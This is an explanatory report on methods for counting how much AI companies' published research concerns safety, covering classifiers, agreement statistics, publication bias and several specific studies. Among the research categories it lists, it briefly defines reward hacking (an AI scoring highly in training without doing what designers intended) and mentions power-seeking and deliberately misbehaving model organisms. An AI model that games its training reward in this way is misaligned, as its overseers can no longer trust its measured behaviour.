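Delaney and colleagues attributed a paper to a company if it appeared on the company's website or its first author worked there. In machine learning, the first author usually does most of the work, so this rule picks out research that the company led.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a looser rule in its Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, an article counts once for every organization with at least one author on it. An article by two people at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo counts as one for each university. The organizations' totals therefore add up to more than the number of articles, and a company gets full credit for a paper even if its only employee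 among the authors just gave some advice. Splitting the credit among the authors' institutions is a compromise, but it has its own problems.

Under any of these rules, the measurer has to recognize the organization's name. The Almanac draws on ETO's Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of over 280 million articles. The corpus's *Documentation* lists some of the names a Google employee might give as their affiliation on a paper: "Google", "Google UK", "Google Cloud Services", "AI Team - Google Research". ETO has software to reconcile such variants, but it doesn't link subsidiaries or divisions to their parent companies. ETO also has no author data for 21% of the articles.

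Mergers also require a rule for which papers to count. Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in April 2023. Delaney and colleagues excluded Google Brain's papers before that date and counted the merged group's papers after it. Some researchers' work therefore enters the count halfway through the period even though what they do hasn't changed, and a chart of the company's yearly output would show a rise partly due to the reorganization.

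### Removing duplicates and writing definitions

The same research may appear as a preprint in January, a conference paper in July and a journal article the next year, sometimes under different titles. ETO treats two records as one article if they share at least two of the following: title, abstract, list of references, and DOI (a permanent identifier that publishers assign). One of these is enough if the records also share a year or the authors' surnames. ETO also merges records from the same year whose titles and abstracts are almost identical. Before matching, it sets aside any title or abstract that occurs more than ten times, because generic ones such as "Introduction" would join unrelated articles. If merged records have different dates, ETO uses the earliest year.

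Someone with a few hundred papers from one company can do all this manually, but should still write down which date determines a paper's year. Otherwise, a paper posted in December and accepted the following May could appear in both annual totals or in neither.

The category definitions should be specific enough that two strangers would apply them the same way. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* is a good model. It defines safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, and adds rules for particular cases. Safety must be an article's main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article isn't enough. The rules include articles on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian values, but not articles arguing that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory. They also include work on robustness,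 explainability and bias, and exclude research agendas, surveys of researchers and most work on privacy. If an article's subject is unclear, the person classifying it should leave it out.

Every definition of safety research needs a rule for borderline papers, but this rule is easy to overlook. Such papers are common, and a measurer who includes them can get a much larger total than one who excludes them.

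Anyone who breaks publications down by topic must also decide whether a paper can belong to more than one category. Delaney and colleagues drew up 11 categories from published research agendas and conversations with experts, and put each paper in the one that fitted best. The shares then add up to 100%, but a paper that uses interpretability tools to detect dishonesty has to go under either interpretability or honesty, which makes the other topic look more neglected than it is.

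### Keywords, human readers and language models

Keyword search is easy to do and repeat, but it picks up irrelevant papers because words have several meanings. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) began with 37,260 abstracts from an archive of research on language processing, where "alignment" can also mean matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation. Requiring at least two terms from a keyword list cut these to 1,089 candidates. Annotators read the titles and abstracts of 790 candidates and judged 497 (63%) to be really about alignment, so a count based on keywords alone would have been far too high. Keyword lists also go out of date (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, 2024). In AI safety, where new terms appear quickly, this can happen within a year or two.

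Classifying papers by hand is the most trustworthy method for a small collection. Delaney and colleagues read the title and abstract of each paper, and read the full text when they weren't sure whether it belonged. But reading 55,794 abstracts, the number in the largest recent study, would take one person about 1,860 hours at two minutes each, or roughly a working year. Over that time, the reader's idea of what counts as safety research would probably drift a little.

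Before language models could classify publications well enough, large collections were usually sorted by a classifier trained on examples that people had labelled. ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles as safety research or not. They then wrote 83 rough rules for guessing the label, most of which matched words or dates, and used them to label a larger set of articles for training the final model. The rules could take account of an article's publication year. This is a concern for measuring trends, because if a recent date makes the "safety" label more likely, some of the measured growth comes from the method.

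An LLM classifier is a language model prompted with instructions for sorting the papers. It can use the full written definition, including the exceptions, and output a reason for each decision. It also needs far fewer hand-labelled examples. For research on computer chips and on language models, Aiken and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarize each abstract in a sentence and then classify the summary.

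Two figures describe how well a classifier does. Precision is the share of the papers it selects that really belong, and recall is the share of the papers that belong that it manages to select. The table shows the results that ETO and Aiken and colleagues report:

| Topic | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Trained classifier | 73% | 80% |
| Cybersecurity | Trained classifier | 80% | 75% |
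| Chip design and manufacture | LLM classifier | 86% | 73% |
| Development of large language models | LLM classifier | 88% | 100% |

The LLM classifiers look better, but they were sorting papers on different topics, and it is easier to tell whether a paper is about chips than whether it is about safety. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, so the figures probably understate what an LLM classifier can do now. Even a better model can't resolve cases that the definition leaves open.

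The methods work well together. Delaney and colleagues sorted their papers by hand, had a language model sort them too, and changed some of their labels after looking at the disagreements. This is probably the best approach for a single company. For a whole conference, the model has to sort all the papers while people check a sample.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers can check a classifier by comparing its labels with a person's. But people disagree too, so it makes sense to first measure how often two people choose the same label. ETO had a second person independently label 256 of its articles, and the two labels matched for 75% of them.

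Whether 75% agreement is good depends on how much agreement to expect by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). It is 1 when two readers always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance.

Suppose the labels for 256 articles came out like this:

| | Second reader: safety | Second reader: not safety | Total |
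|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: safety | 96 | 32 | 128 |
| First reader: not safety | 32 | 96 | 128 |
| Total | 128 | 128 | 256 |

The readers agree on 96 + 96 = 192 articles, which is 75%. Each reader labels half the articles "safety". If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "safety" for a quarter of the articles and "not safety" for another quarter, so the chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

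Suppose that safety articles are rarer. Both readers label 16 articles "safety" and 176 "not safety", and they split on the other 64 as before. They still agree on 192 articles, or 75%. But each reader now rejects 81% of the articles, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about 70% of the time. Kappa falls to 0.18. The readers agree on only 16 of the 80 articles that at least one of them called safety, and almost all of their 75% agreement comes from articles that were easy to reject.

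By convention, researchers often want a kappa of at least 0.6 before they rely on a set of labels. A lower kappa usually means that the definition needs work, and the best remedy is for the readers to review the papers they disagreed on and add a rule for each kind of paper. Until they do, a high score for the classifier means little. If two readers agree with each other only 75% of the time, a classifier that agrees with one of them 90% of the time has mostly learned that reader's habits.

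### False positives in a rare category

Safety papers are hard to count accurately because they are a small minority in most collections. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 papers, or 4%, are about safety. A classifier finds all 400, but also wrongly selects 2% of the other 9,600, which adds 192 papers to its list. Nearly a third of the list is then wrong, and the measured safety share is 5.9% instead of 4%.

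The same error makes growth look smaller. If the true share had been 1% a few years earlier, the classifier would have found 100 safety papers and 198 false positives, for a measured share of 3%. A fourfold rise in the true share would therefore look like a doubling.

A measurer who knows the error rates can correct for them. The true share is the measured share minus the false-positive rate, divided by the recall minus the false-positive rate. In the example, this is (5.92% − 2%)/(100% − 2%), which gives 4% again. The false-positive rate is hard to find out because it depends on which papers the measurer tests.

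ETO's published scores imply that about 31% of the labelled articles used to test its classifier were about safety, and that the classifier wrongly selected about 13% of the others. (At that proportion, 75% agreement between readers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4.) The false-positive rate across all AI research must be far lower, because a rate of 13% would mean labelling more than 13% of all AI research as safety, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the share at about 2%. ETO had chosen the test articles because they might be about safety, so they included many near misses, whereas an ordinary paper on image compression is easy to reject. The test doesn't show how much lower the real rate is, and even a rate of 1% would mean that about half of the articles ETO counts as safety are false positives. ETO warns of false positives and calls its numbers estimates.

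It is better to test the classifier on the papers it will be used to count. Reading a random 200 of the papers it selected gives a direct estimate of its precision. Recall is harder to estimate. If someone reads a random 300 of the 9,408 papers that the classifier in the example rejected and finds no safety papers, up to 1% of them (94 papers) could still be about safety. Reading the rejected papers that contain a safety keyword will find mistakes much faster, but it can't give the overall rate of missed papers.

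### Publishing the data

The measurer should publish the classifier's prompt, the name of the model and the date of the search, as well as the rule and the labelled list of papers. It also helps to report how many papers each step removed, as *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* does down to its final set of 281. A reader of Delaney and colleagues asked for a diagram showing this because it would have made the paper's method easier to follow.

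ETO can't publish its corpus because some of the data belongs to commercial providers, but it offers labels for OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. According to ETO's *Documentation*, each work is marked true, false or null for AI safety. Someone studying one company could select its papers in OpenAlex and get a preliminary count within a day. The nulls include papers that have no English title or abstract, because the classifier wasn't run on them. Counting nulls as false could therefore leave out a Chinese company's safety research.

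### Safety papers from three companies, 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues' study is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains a clear example of a count made by hand. They ended up with 80 papers:

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
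| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand. Unlearning means removing a model's ability to do certain dangerous tasks. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.

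Delaney and colleagues originally reported 61 papers in eight categories. They issued a corrected version in September 2024 because problems in their code had wrongly excluded some relevant arXiv papers. The correction raised the total by 31%, to 80, but didn't change their main advice, since they named the same three neglected areas in both versions. The number of papers in a nearly empty category is evidently more robust than the total. They didn't update their statement that Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, although the category now has 19, so an accurate figure by company requires a recount from the published list.

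The definition affects the results even more than the bug did. A strict rule that counted all work on human feedback as capabilities research would leave 49 papers, and interpretability would become the largest category, with 39% of the total instead of 24%.

### The 2026 conference tracker

The largest recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. An LLM, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each of the 55,794 papers by title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

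| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which hadn't yet taken place. This probably makes little difference to the share, because the three conferences have had similar shares, but the number of papers for the full year will be higher.

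The write-up doesn't report the classifier's precision or recall, so false positives could explain some of the rise. In 2019, the classifier selected nine of 2,701 papers, so even if all nine were mistakes, its false-positive rate that year was only 0.33%. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers selected in 2026 would be wrong. The rate may well have risen, because many more papers on language models now resemble safety research without quite being it, but it would have to be many times higher to explain most of the growth.

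The boundary between the classes is a bigger source of doubt, and the researchers call it "inherently fuzzy". Interpretability is the largest safety topic, with 657 papers, but explainable AI belongs to a different class even though both fields try to show why a model gave its answer. A slightly different prompt might move many papers from one class to the other. The next largest safety topics are alignment training with 457 papers, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause failures) with 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) with 286. Together with interpretability, they make up 73% of the total.

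The classifier also scored how central safety was to each paper on a seven-point scale. A stricter count could include only papers with high scores. The scale doesn't measure how much a paper matters for catastrophic risk. The researchers wanted to score this too, but found that language models were poor at assessing it and that people could disagree.

The study then searched the full text of the safety papers for names from its own list of safety organizations and funders, and used a language model to check each match. The results depend heavily on what counts as an organization's paper. Google DeepMind led 42 papers, but 107 had at least one Google DeepMind author. Counted the second way, OpenAI had 74 papers and Anthropic 51.

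Counting only the lead organization puts MATS, a fellowship program for new safety researchers, first with 48 papers, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, second with 46. This ranking is slightly unfair to companies because the researchers were deliberately more lenient with other organizations. They credited a company only with papers its employees led, but sometimes credited Mila with papers its members had only co-written or mentored. They also estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, partly because they checked only the first page and the start of the acknowledgments.

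In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organization or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the researchers could retrieve had such a link. The search missed another 45 papers because their titles had changed between acceptance and publication. The researchers conclude that most of the growth has come from outside the dedicated safety community. That is probably right, but a list compiled by hand tends to miss new safety organizations, and their papers are then counted as coming from outside that community.

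The tracker's most important limitation is that it misses a great deal of safety research, which appears in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. The researchers therefore describe it as a study of how safety is entering mainstream AI research. It is a poor basis for estimating a company's total safety research output.

### Earlier bibliographies and the Georgetown counts

People were compiling lists of safety research well before language models could help. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) was partly meant to help donors assess organizations. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale. Riedel and Deibel tried to find everything that 17 safety-focused organizations had produced in traditional formats since 2016. They collected about 360 such items and added about 570 others less systematically, mostly by asking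 the organizations for lists and following up references in review articles.

This made the database favour organizations that answered their emails. A reader pointed out that it included a robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors, but not another paper that the same first author had written that year without DeepMind co-authors. The missing paper had four times as many citations. Riedel replied that it was borderline under their criteria, and that if the database was inconsistent, they should fix it by dropping similar DeepMind papers as well.

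The database also shows that counts for the latest year can be misleading. Technical papers from the safety organizations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the drop, though possible causes included the pandemic and a shift toward blog posts. They also knew that new papers take time to reach the organizations' lists and the review articles, so some of the drop may have come from searching too early. They warned readers not to draw strong conclusions from any of the data until someone had explained the drop.

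*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) collected alignment articles and trained a classifier on them that found relevant articles the collection had missed. Others still prefer human judgement, including Arb Research, whose *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists research agendas and their papers. Arb Research concedes that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that already lends itself to a paper.

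ETO's counts are much larger than any of these. ETO published the first in 2024, in *The state of global AI safety research*, and has updated it twice. The latest update, on its *AI safety* page, lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall.

| Period | Safety articles | Share with an American author |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% |
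| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% |

The decline in the last column must come from a change in the data rather than a fall in American output. The second row implies about 13,500 American articles, and the third has fewer, even though it covers 2024 instead of 2018 and ETO reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* says that it stopped using Web of Science, a large commercial database, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improved data on authors' affiliations. Figures from different releases therefore shouldn't go on the same chart.

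In its latest release, ETO also counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10% of all AI research in English. That implies a total of about 2 million articles, and a safety share of a little under 3%. Over the same six years, the conference tracker found 585 safety papers, or 1.9% of those accepted. The shares are fairly close, but ETO's count of safety articles is nearly a hundred times larger because it covers journals and preprints from around the world and includes research on bias and explainability.

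ETO's list of companies shows how broad its definition is. Microsoft has 326 safety articles, IBM 241 and Amazon 194. Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and household appliances, is in the top ten with 93, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

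## Correcting for research that is never published

Even a perfect count of a company's papers would misrepresent its research, because the company chooses what to publish. It usually has more reason to withhold a capabilities finding than a safety finding, so safety tends to make up a larger share of its papers than of its research as a whole.

### Why research stays unpublished

A company that discovers a cheaper way to train models gains little by telling its competitors. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, Albergotti (2024) recalls asking the chief executive of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries. The executive "looked at me like I was crazy." Anthropic's stated policy at the time was to publish all of its safety research and hold back capabilities findings for competitive reasons. If a company did only these two kinds of research and followed such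 a policy strictly, its safety share measured by papers would be 100%, even if only one in fifty of its researchers worked on safety.

Some safety research stays secret too. Delaney and colleagues point out that some of it also makes models more capable, so publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments. A detailed paper on defending models against attack could also show attackers what they have to get past. Interpretability papers carry little of this risk, so counting papers by topic probably overstates the amount of interpretability research relative to robustness research. If the companies had published 90% of their interpretability projects but only 45% of their robustness projects, the 19 interpretability papers and 10 robustness papers that Delaney and colleagues counted would represent about 21 and 22 projects.

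A lot of research of both kinds goes unpublished simply because writing papers takes time. A researcher whose fix already works in the company's next model may see little point in spending a month writing it up.

Companies may also hold back results that make them look bad. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) compares this to the tobacco industry, whose own studies were much more favorable to its products than independent research was. A company can mislead people without faking anything, by publishing accurate studies of its products' benefits and leaving out the harms. Outsiders can rarely detect this without internal records.

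### How withholding changes the safety share

Suppose a company finishes 200 research projects in a year, 20 on safety and 180 on capabilities. It publishes 15 of the safety projects and 30 of the capabilities projects. The true safety share is 20/200, or 10%, but the published share is 15/45, or 33%. If the company does the same work the next year but publishes only 15 of the capabilities projects, the published share rises to 50% while the true share stays at 10%.

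The size of the bias depends on how much more likely the company is to publish a safety project than a capabilities project. If it publishes a fraction *p* of its safety projects and a fraction *q* of its capabilities projects, then

published odds = true odds × (*p*/*q*),

where the odds are the number of safety projects divided by the number of capabilities projects. In the first year, *p* is 75% and *q* is 16.7%, so *p*/*q* is 4.5. The true odds of 1 to 9 become published odds of 1 to 2, which is a share of 33%.

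The same formula works backwards. A published share of 33% is compatible with very different true shares:

| *p*/*q* | True safety share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 4.5 | 10% |
| 9 | 5% |

If a company withholds safety and capabilities research at the same rate, the safety share of its published work matches the share of all its work, no matter how much it withholds. The amount of safety research will still look too small. For example, an outsider might see 15 safety projects when the company did 20. Outsiders don't know how much the companies left unpublished, so the small total in Delaney and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks about where most safety research is done. One reader thought it was strong evidence that most comes from outside the top labs, which may well be true.

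### Changes in publication policy

A constant bias would at least leave trends visible. But several leading companies have reportedly changed what they allow their researchers to publish.

The best-documented case of withheld research is at Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) says the report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* (Sherwood News), researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work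 that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Some of that work could easily count as safety research. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

Even a delay in publication can create a false trend. If the imaginary company puts a six-month embargo on all its capabilities papers from January 1, only 15 of them will appear that year instead of 30, and the safety share of its published papers will rise from 33% to 50%. The following year, 30 capabilities papers will appear again and the share will fall back to 33%. An analyst who didn't know about the embargo might conclude that the company's commitment to safety had grown and then declined.

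At Meta, the change affected the Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR), which had been unusually free to share its work. In autumn 2025, the company began requiring an additional review before FAIR could publish, according to The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*. Meta had also been pushing the lab to contribute more to its products.

The accusation against OpenAI concerns research on AI's economic effects, which counts as safety research only under a broad definition. Four people told Wired that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing findings on possible harm to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this had contributed to at least two people leaving the economic research team. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope.

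Reports by outside evaluators, who test the companies' models, may be subject to such filters too. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what these evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarizes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

Industry-wide evidence also suggests, though less directly, that companies are withholding research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, and that developers released 80 of the year's 95 notable models without their training code. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the percentage of papers with industry funding had declined by 14% since 2020. This could be a sign of secrecy, but it could also mean that other researchers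 are publishing more. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), an analysis of 11 years of papers from five leading conferences, suggests that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to applications. This is conjecture, but it is consistent with the reports from inside the companies.

### Finke's study of three companies

The comparison of leading AI companies in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) shows how easily these problems can produce a striking but doubtful result. It used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which began only in 2023.

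Finke gave each title to a Gemini model, which estimated the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company showing how the share of its work that was about safety changed over time.

Most surprisingly, Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, showed what Finke called a "very robust downwards trend." OpenAI's share was rising, and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation came mostly from the 2023 era, and that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI by their current output might rank them equally.

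When Finke cross-posted the study to the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that it had missed a separate alignment site, the only place Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. The reader asked Claude for examples, and it listed 15 entries and added "and many others". One entry covered fellowship program announcements, which aren't research, but most of the others clearly were research. Even 14 more posts would have substantially increased Anthropic's count of 86. Finke agreed that a second version of the study should include the site, and published the model's classifications for others to check.

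Leaving out a site can reverse a trend as well as lower a total. Suppose a company publishes ten safety posts and ten others in 2023, all on its main blog. In 2025 it publishes 30 safety posts and 20 others, but puts 20 of the safety posts on a new site. Its true safety share rises from 50% to 60%, but someone who counts only the main blog sees it fall from 50% to 33%. It's unclear without a recount whether a omitted site explains the whole decline in Finke's data. Until someone does that recount, the decline isn't good evidence about Anthropic's research.

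Another reader objected to the comparison with DeepMind, which does much more research unrelated to language models such as Gemini than the other two companies do. Google DeepMind's index for January 2025 lists a safety paper on reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing what the designers wanted) and a paper called "Foundations of Algorithmic Thermodynamics". The company can publish science like the latter freely while keeping its work on language models secret. Hiding work on Gemini biases DeepMind's published safety share upward, while publishing unrelated science biases it downward, and nobody outside the company can say which effect is larger.

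Finke assumed that successful research would become public within about six months. The reader replied that companies rarely share research that improves their leading models, so answering the question would require non-public data.

Finke described the study in the cross-post as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to the intended question. Finke thought the biggest fault was counting every item equally, although a paper on DeepMind's index is quite different from a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seemed to have a higher bar for posting than Anthropic. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's safety share might not have changed, because the people working on products such as Claude Code might just have become more vocal. Finke thought a better version would use preprints and weight them by estimated effort.

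The classification adds further errors. A title such as "Putting up Bumpers", one of the posts on the missing site, hardly suggests that the post is about safety. If ten posts each have a 40% chance of being about safety, about four probably are, but rounding each probability makes the count zero. 59 posts over ten years is only about six a year, so a few mistakes could noticeably change OpenAI's curve. Finke noted that even the 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did.

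### Ways to correct the count

A measurer can look for missing research in blogs and in system cards, the documents that companies release with new models to describe how they tested them. Including these sources improves an estimate of how much safety research a company does, but can make the estimated safety share less accurate. In the example with 20 safety and 180 capabilities projects, suppose that blogs and system cards reveal the five missing safety projects and nothing new about capabilities. The published safety share rises from 33% to 40%, even further from the true 10%. The items are also hard to compare, since a system card may report dozens of experiments while a blog post describes one.

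Restricting the count to work on frontier language models would make the comparison more relevant by removing DeepMind's protein and physics papers. But these are the kind of non-safety papers that companies are most willing to publish. If a company publishes 20 safety papers, 20 on language-model capabilities and 60 on other science, the restriction raises its safety share from 20% to 50%. The new denominator still counts only published papers, and most work on frontier language models may be secret.

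Comparing a company only with its own past avoids the problem that companies differ in what they call a paper. The comparison works if *p*/*q* stays the same. In the example, if the true share doubled from 10% to 20% and the company kept publishing at the same rates, the published share would rise from 33% to 53%. This would correctly show an increase, but not its size. A measurer should mark every known change in publication policy on the chart and avoid drawing a trend across it. Policies have reportedly changed so much since 2024 that this may leave only short stretches of usable data.

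Delaney and colleagues' analysis of companies' incentives also helps to adjust for unpublished work. When a topic has few papers, there may still be much unpublished work on it if companies have strong incentives to study it, but a real gap is more likely if those incentives are weak. Delaney and colleagues judged that RLHF already helps a company's reputation, whereas debate between AI systems was too undeveloped to bring much benefit yet.

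This is useful for choosing which topics to fund, but it can't produce a corrected safety share because it doesn't estimate how many projects are missing. Delaney and colleagues also left the values of companies' leaders and employees out of the analysis, although reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motivation for starting all three companies. The direction of an incentive can also be debatable. Delaney and colleagues suggested that companies might avoid training models to misbehave in order to study them, because alarming results could lead to new regulation. A reader replied that if such models proved hard to create, that would be evidence that alignment is easier, which would weaken the case for regulation.

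The incentive to do research also differs from the incentive to publish it. Companies have reason to do safety work that makes their products more useful, but also to hide it from competitors. Papers would then be an especially poor guide to the most profitable safety topics. However, the reader who told Finke that only non-public data would be adequate also thought that many companies were still good about publishing commercially useful safety work.

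The most direct correction is to ask insiders what fraction of their projects they publish. They wouldn't have to reveal what the projects were about. If safety staff say they publish three-quarters of their projects and capabilities staff say one-sixth, then from 15 published safety papers and 30 capabilities papers we can estimate that the company did 20 safety projects and 180 capabilities projects.

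The answers will be rough. Researchers may know only their own team's record, confidentiality agreements may stop them from answering, and those who talk to outsiders may be unusually unhappy with their employer. Researchers may also disagree about whether an abandoned experiment counts as a project. But rough answers can still help a lot. If the true figure is anywhere between one-tenth and one-quarter, rather than the one-sixth that capabilities staff estimated, the safety share is between 6% and 14%, still far below the 33% calculated from published papers.

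## Weighing papers by authorship, citations and quality

A complete list of a company's research would still mislead if every paper counted equally. A short note on a flaw in one benchmark would count as much as the paper that showed the industry how to turn a language model into a useful chatbot. Evaluators can instead weight papers by how many of the authors worked at the company, how often other papers cite them, whether independent researchers have confirmed the results, or whether anyone uses the findings in a deployed system. These weights favor quite different kinds of research.

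### Dividing credit among authors

Suppose a paper has four authors. Two work at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at MIT, and the Stanford researcher is the first author. Three common rules divide the credit as follows:

| Rule | OpenAI | Stanford | MIT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| First author only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fractional authorship | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

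Fractional authorship gives each institution its authors' share of a paper, so the credits add up to the number of papers. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) mentions the view that full and fractional counting measure different things, with full counting measuring participation. This seems right. If half of a safety paper's authors work at OpenAI, then OpenAI took part in one project, but half a paper is a better estimate of how much of the work it did.

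Full counting favors institutions that collaborate a lot. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012), which compares 500 universities, prefers fractional counting because full counting counts joint papers several times, and joint papers tend to attract more citations. The choice made little difference to the universities' shares of highly cited papers, which had a correlation of 0.97 between the two methods. It probably matters more for AI companies, which often supply one or two authors to a project that someone else leads. In the 2026 conference tracker, Google DeepMind had authors on more than twice as many safety papers as it led.

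One objection to fractional counting is that it discourages collaboration, but *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) argues that it is neutral and that full counting gives collaboration an unfair advantage. A more serious problem is that fractional counting assumes all authors did equal work. If an Anthropic researcher supervises three outside fellows, Anthropic gets a quarter of the paper, even if it supplied the idea and the computing power. If a company with two authors alongside two outsiders also lists four engineers who kept the chips running, its credit rises from 50% to 75%. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) describes many alternatives, but any formula based on a list of names has to rely on assumptions about who did what.

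### Five companies and six universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues used fractional authorship to compare five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Most of the data came from OpenAlex, but OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so they added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

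A keyword search first selected about half the papers, those with words such as "safety", "bias", "testing" or "trust" in their titles or abstracts. A language model then rejected about two-thirds of these and put each remaining paper into one of eight categories. The write-up gives three different names for this model, so the classification would be hard to repeat exactly.

Their definition of safety research is broad. It covers policy as well as technical work, products already on the market, and research that makes models more reliable. The alignment category includes making AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", which admits a good deal of work that is only partly about safety.

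The adjustment for authorship removed nearly half of the papers but changed the safety share only slightly:

| | All papers | Safety papers | Safety share | All papers, adjusted | Safety papers, adjusted | Safety share, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 2,540 | 383 | 15.1% | 1,527 | 255 | 16.7% |
| Universities | 6,899 | 795 | 11.5% | 3,578 | 438 | 12.2% |
| Both | 9,439 | 1,178 | 12.5% | 5,105 | 693 | 13.6% |

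The rows that Strauss and colleagues label "All Generative AI" leave out the safety papers, so these shares are easy to get wrong. For the companies, the correct denominator is 383 safety papers + 2,157 papers in that row = 2,540. Dividing 383 by 2,157 gives 17.8%, which is too high.

Adjusting for fractional authorship raises the safety share because the companies had fewer outside co-authors on their safety papers than on their other papers. The adjustment lowers the count of safety papers by a third, from 383 to 255, and the count of other papers by 41%. In this study, it therefore has a large effect on the measured amount of safety research and a much smaller effect on the share.

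Some of the study's other choices affect comparisons between institutions. If an author had two affiliations and only one was on the list of eleven, that institution got all of the author's credit. The label "Google DeepMind" includes the rest of Google. Strauss and colleagues counted all research posts on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites as generative AI research, except for a few types such as system cards, while papers from OpenAlex counted only if they contained a term such as "language model".

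One of the main findings is that only 4% of corporate papers deal with high-stakes areas of deployment, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. That is 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers on all generative AI topics, not only safety, after the adjustment for authorship. The universities' figure is 217 of 3,578, or 6%.

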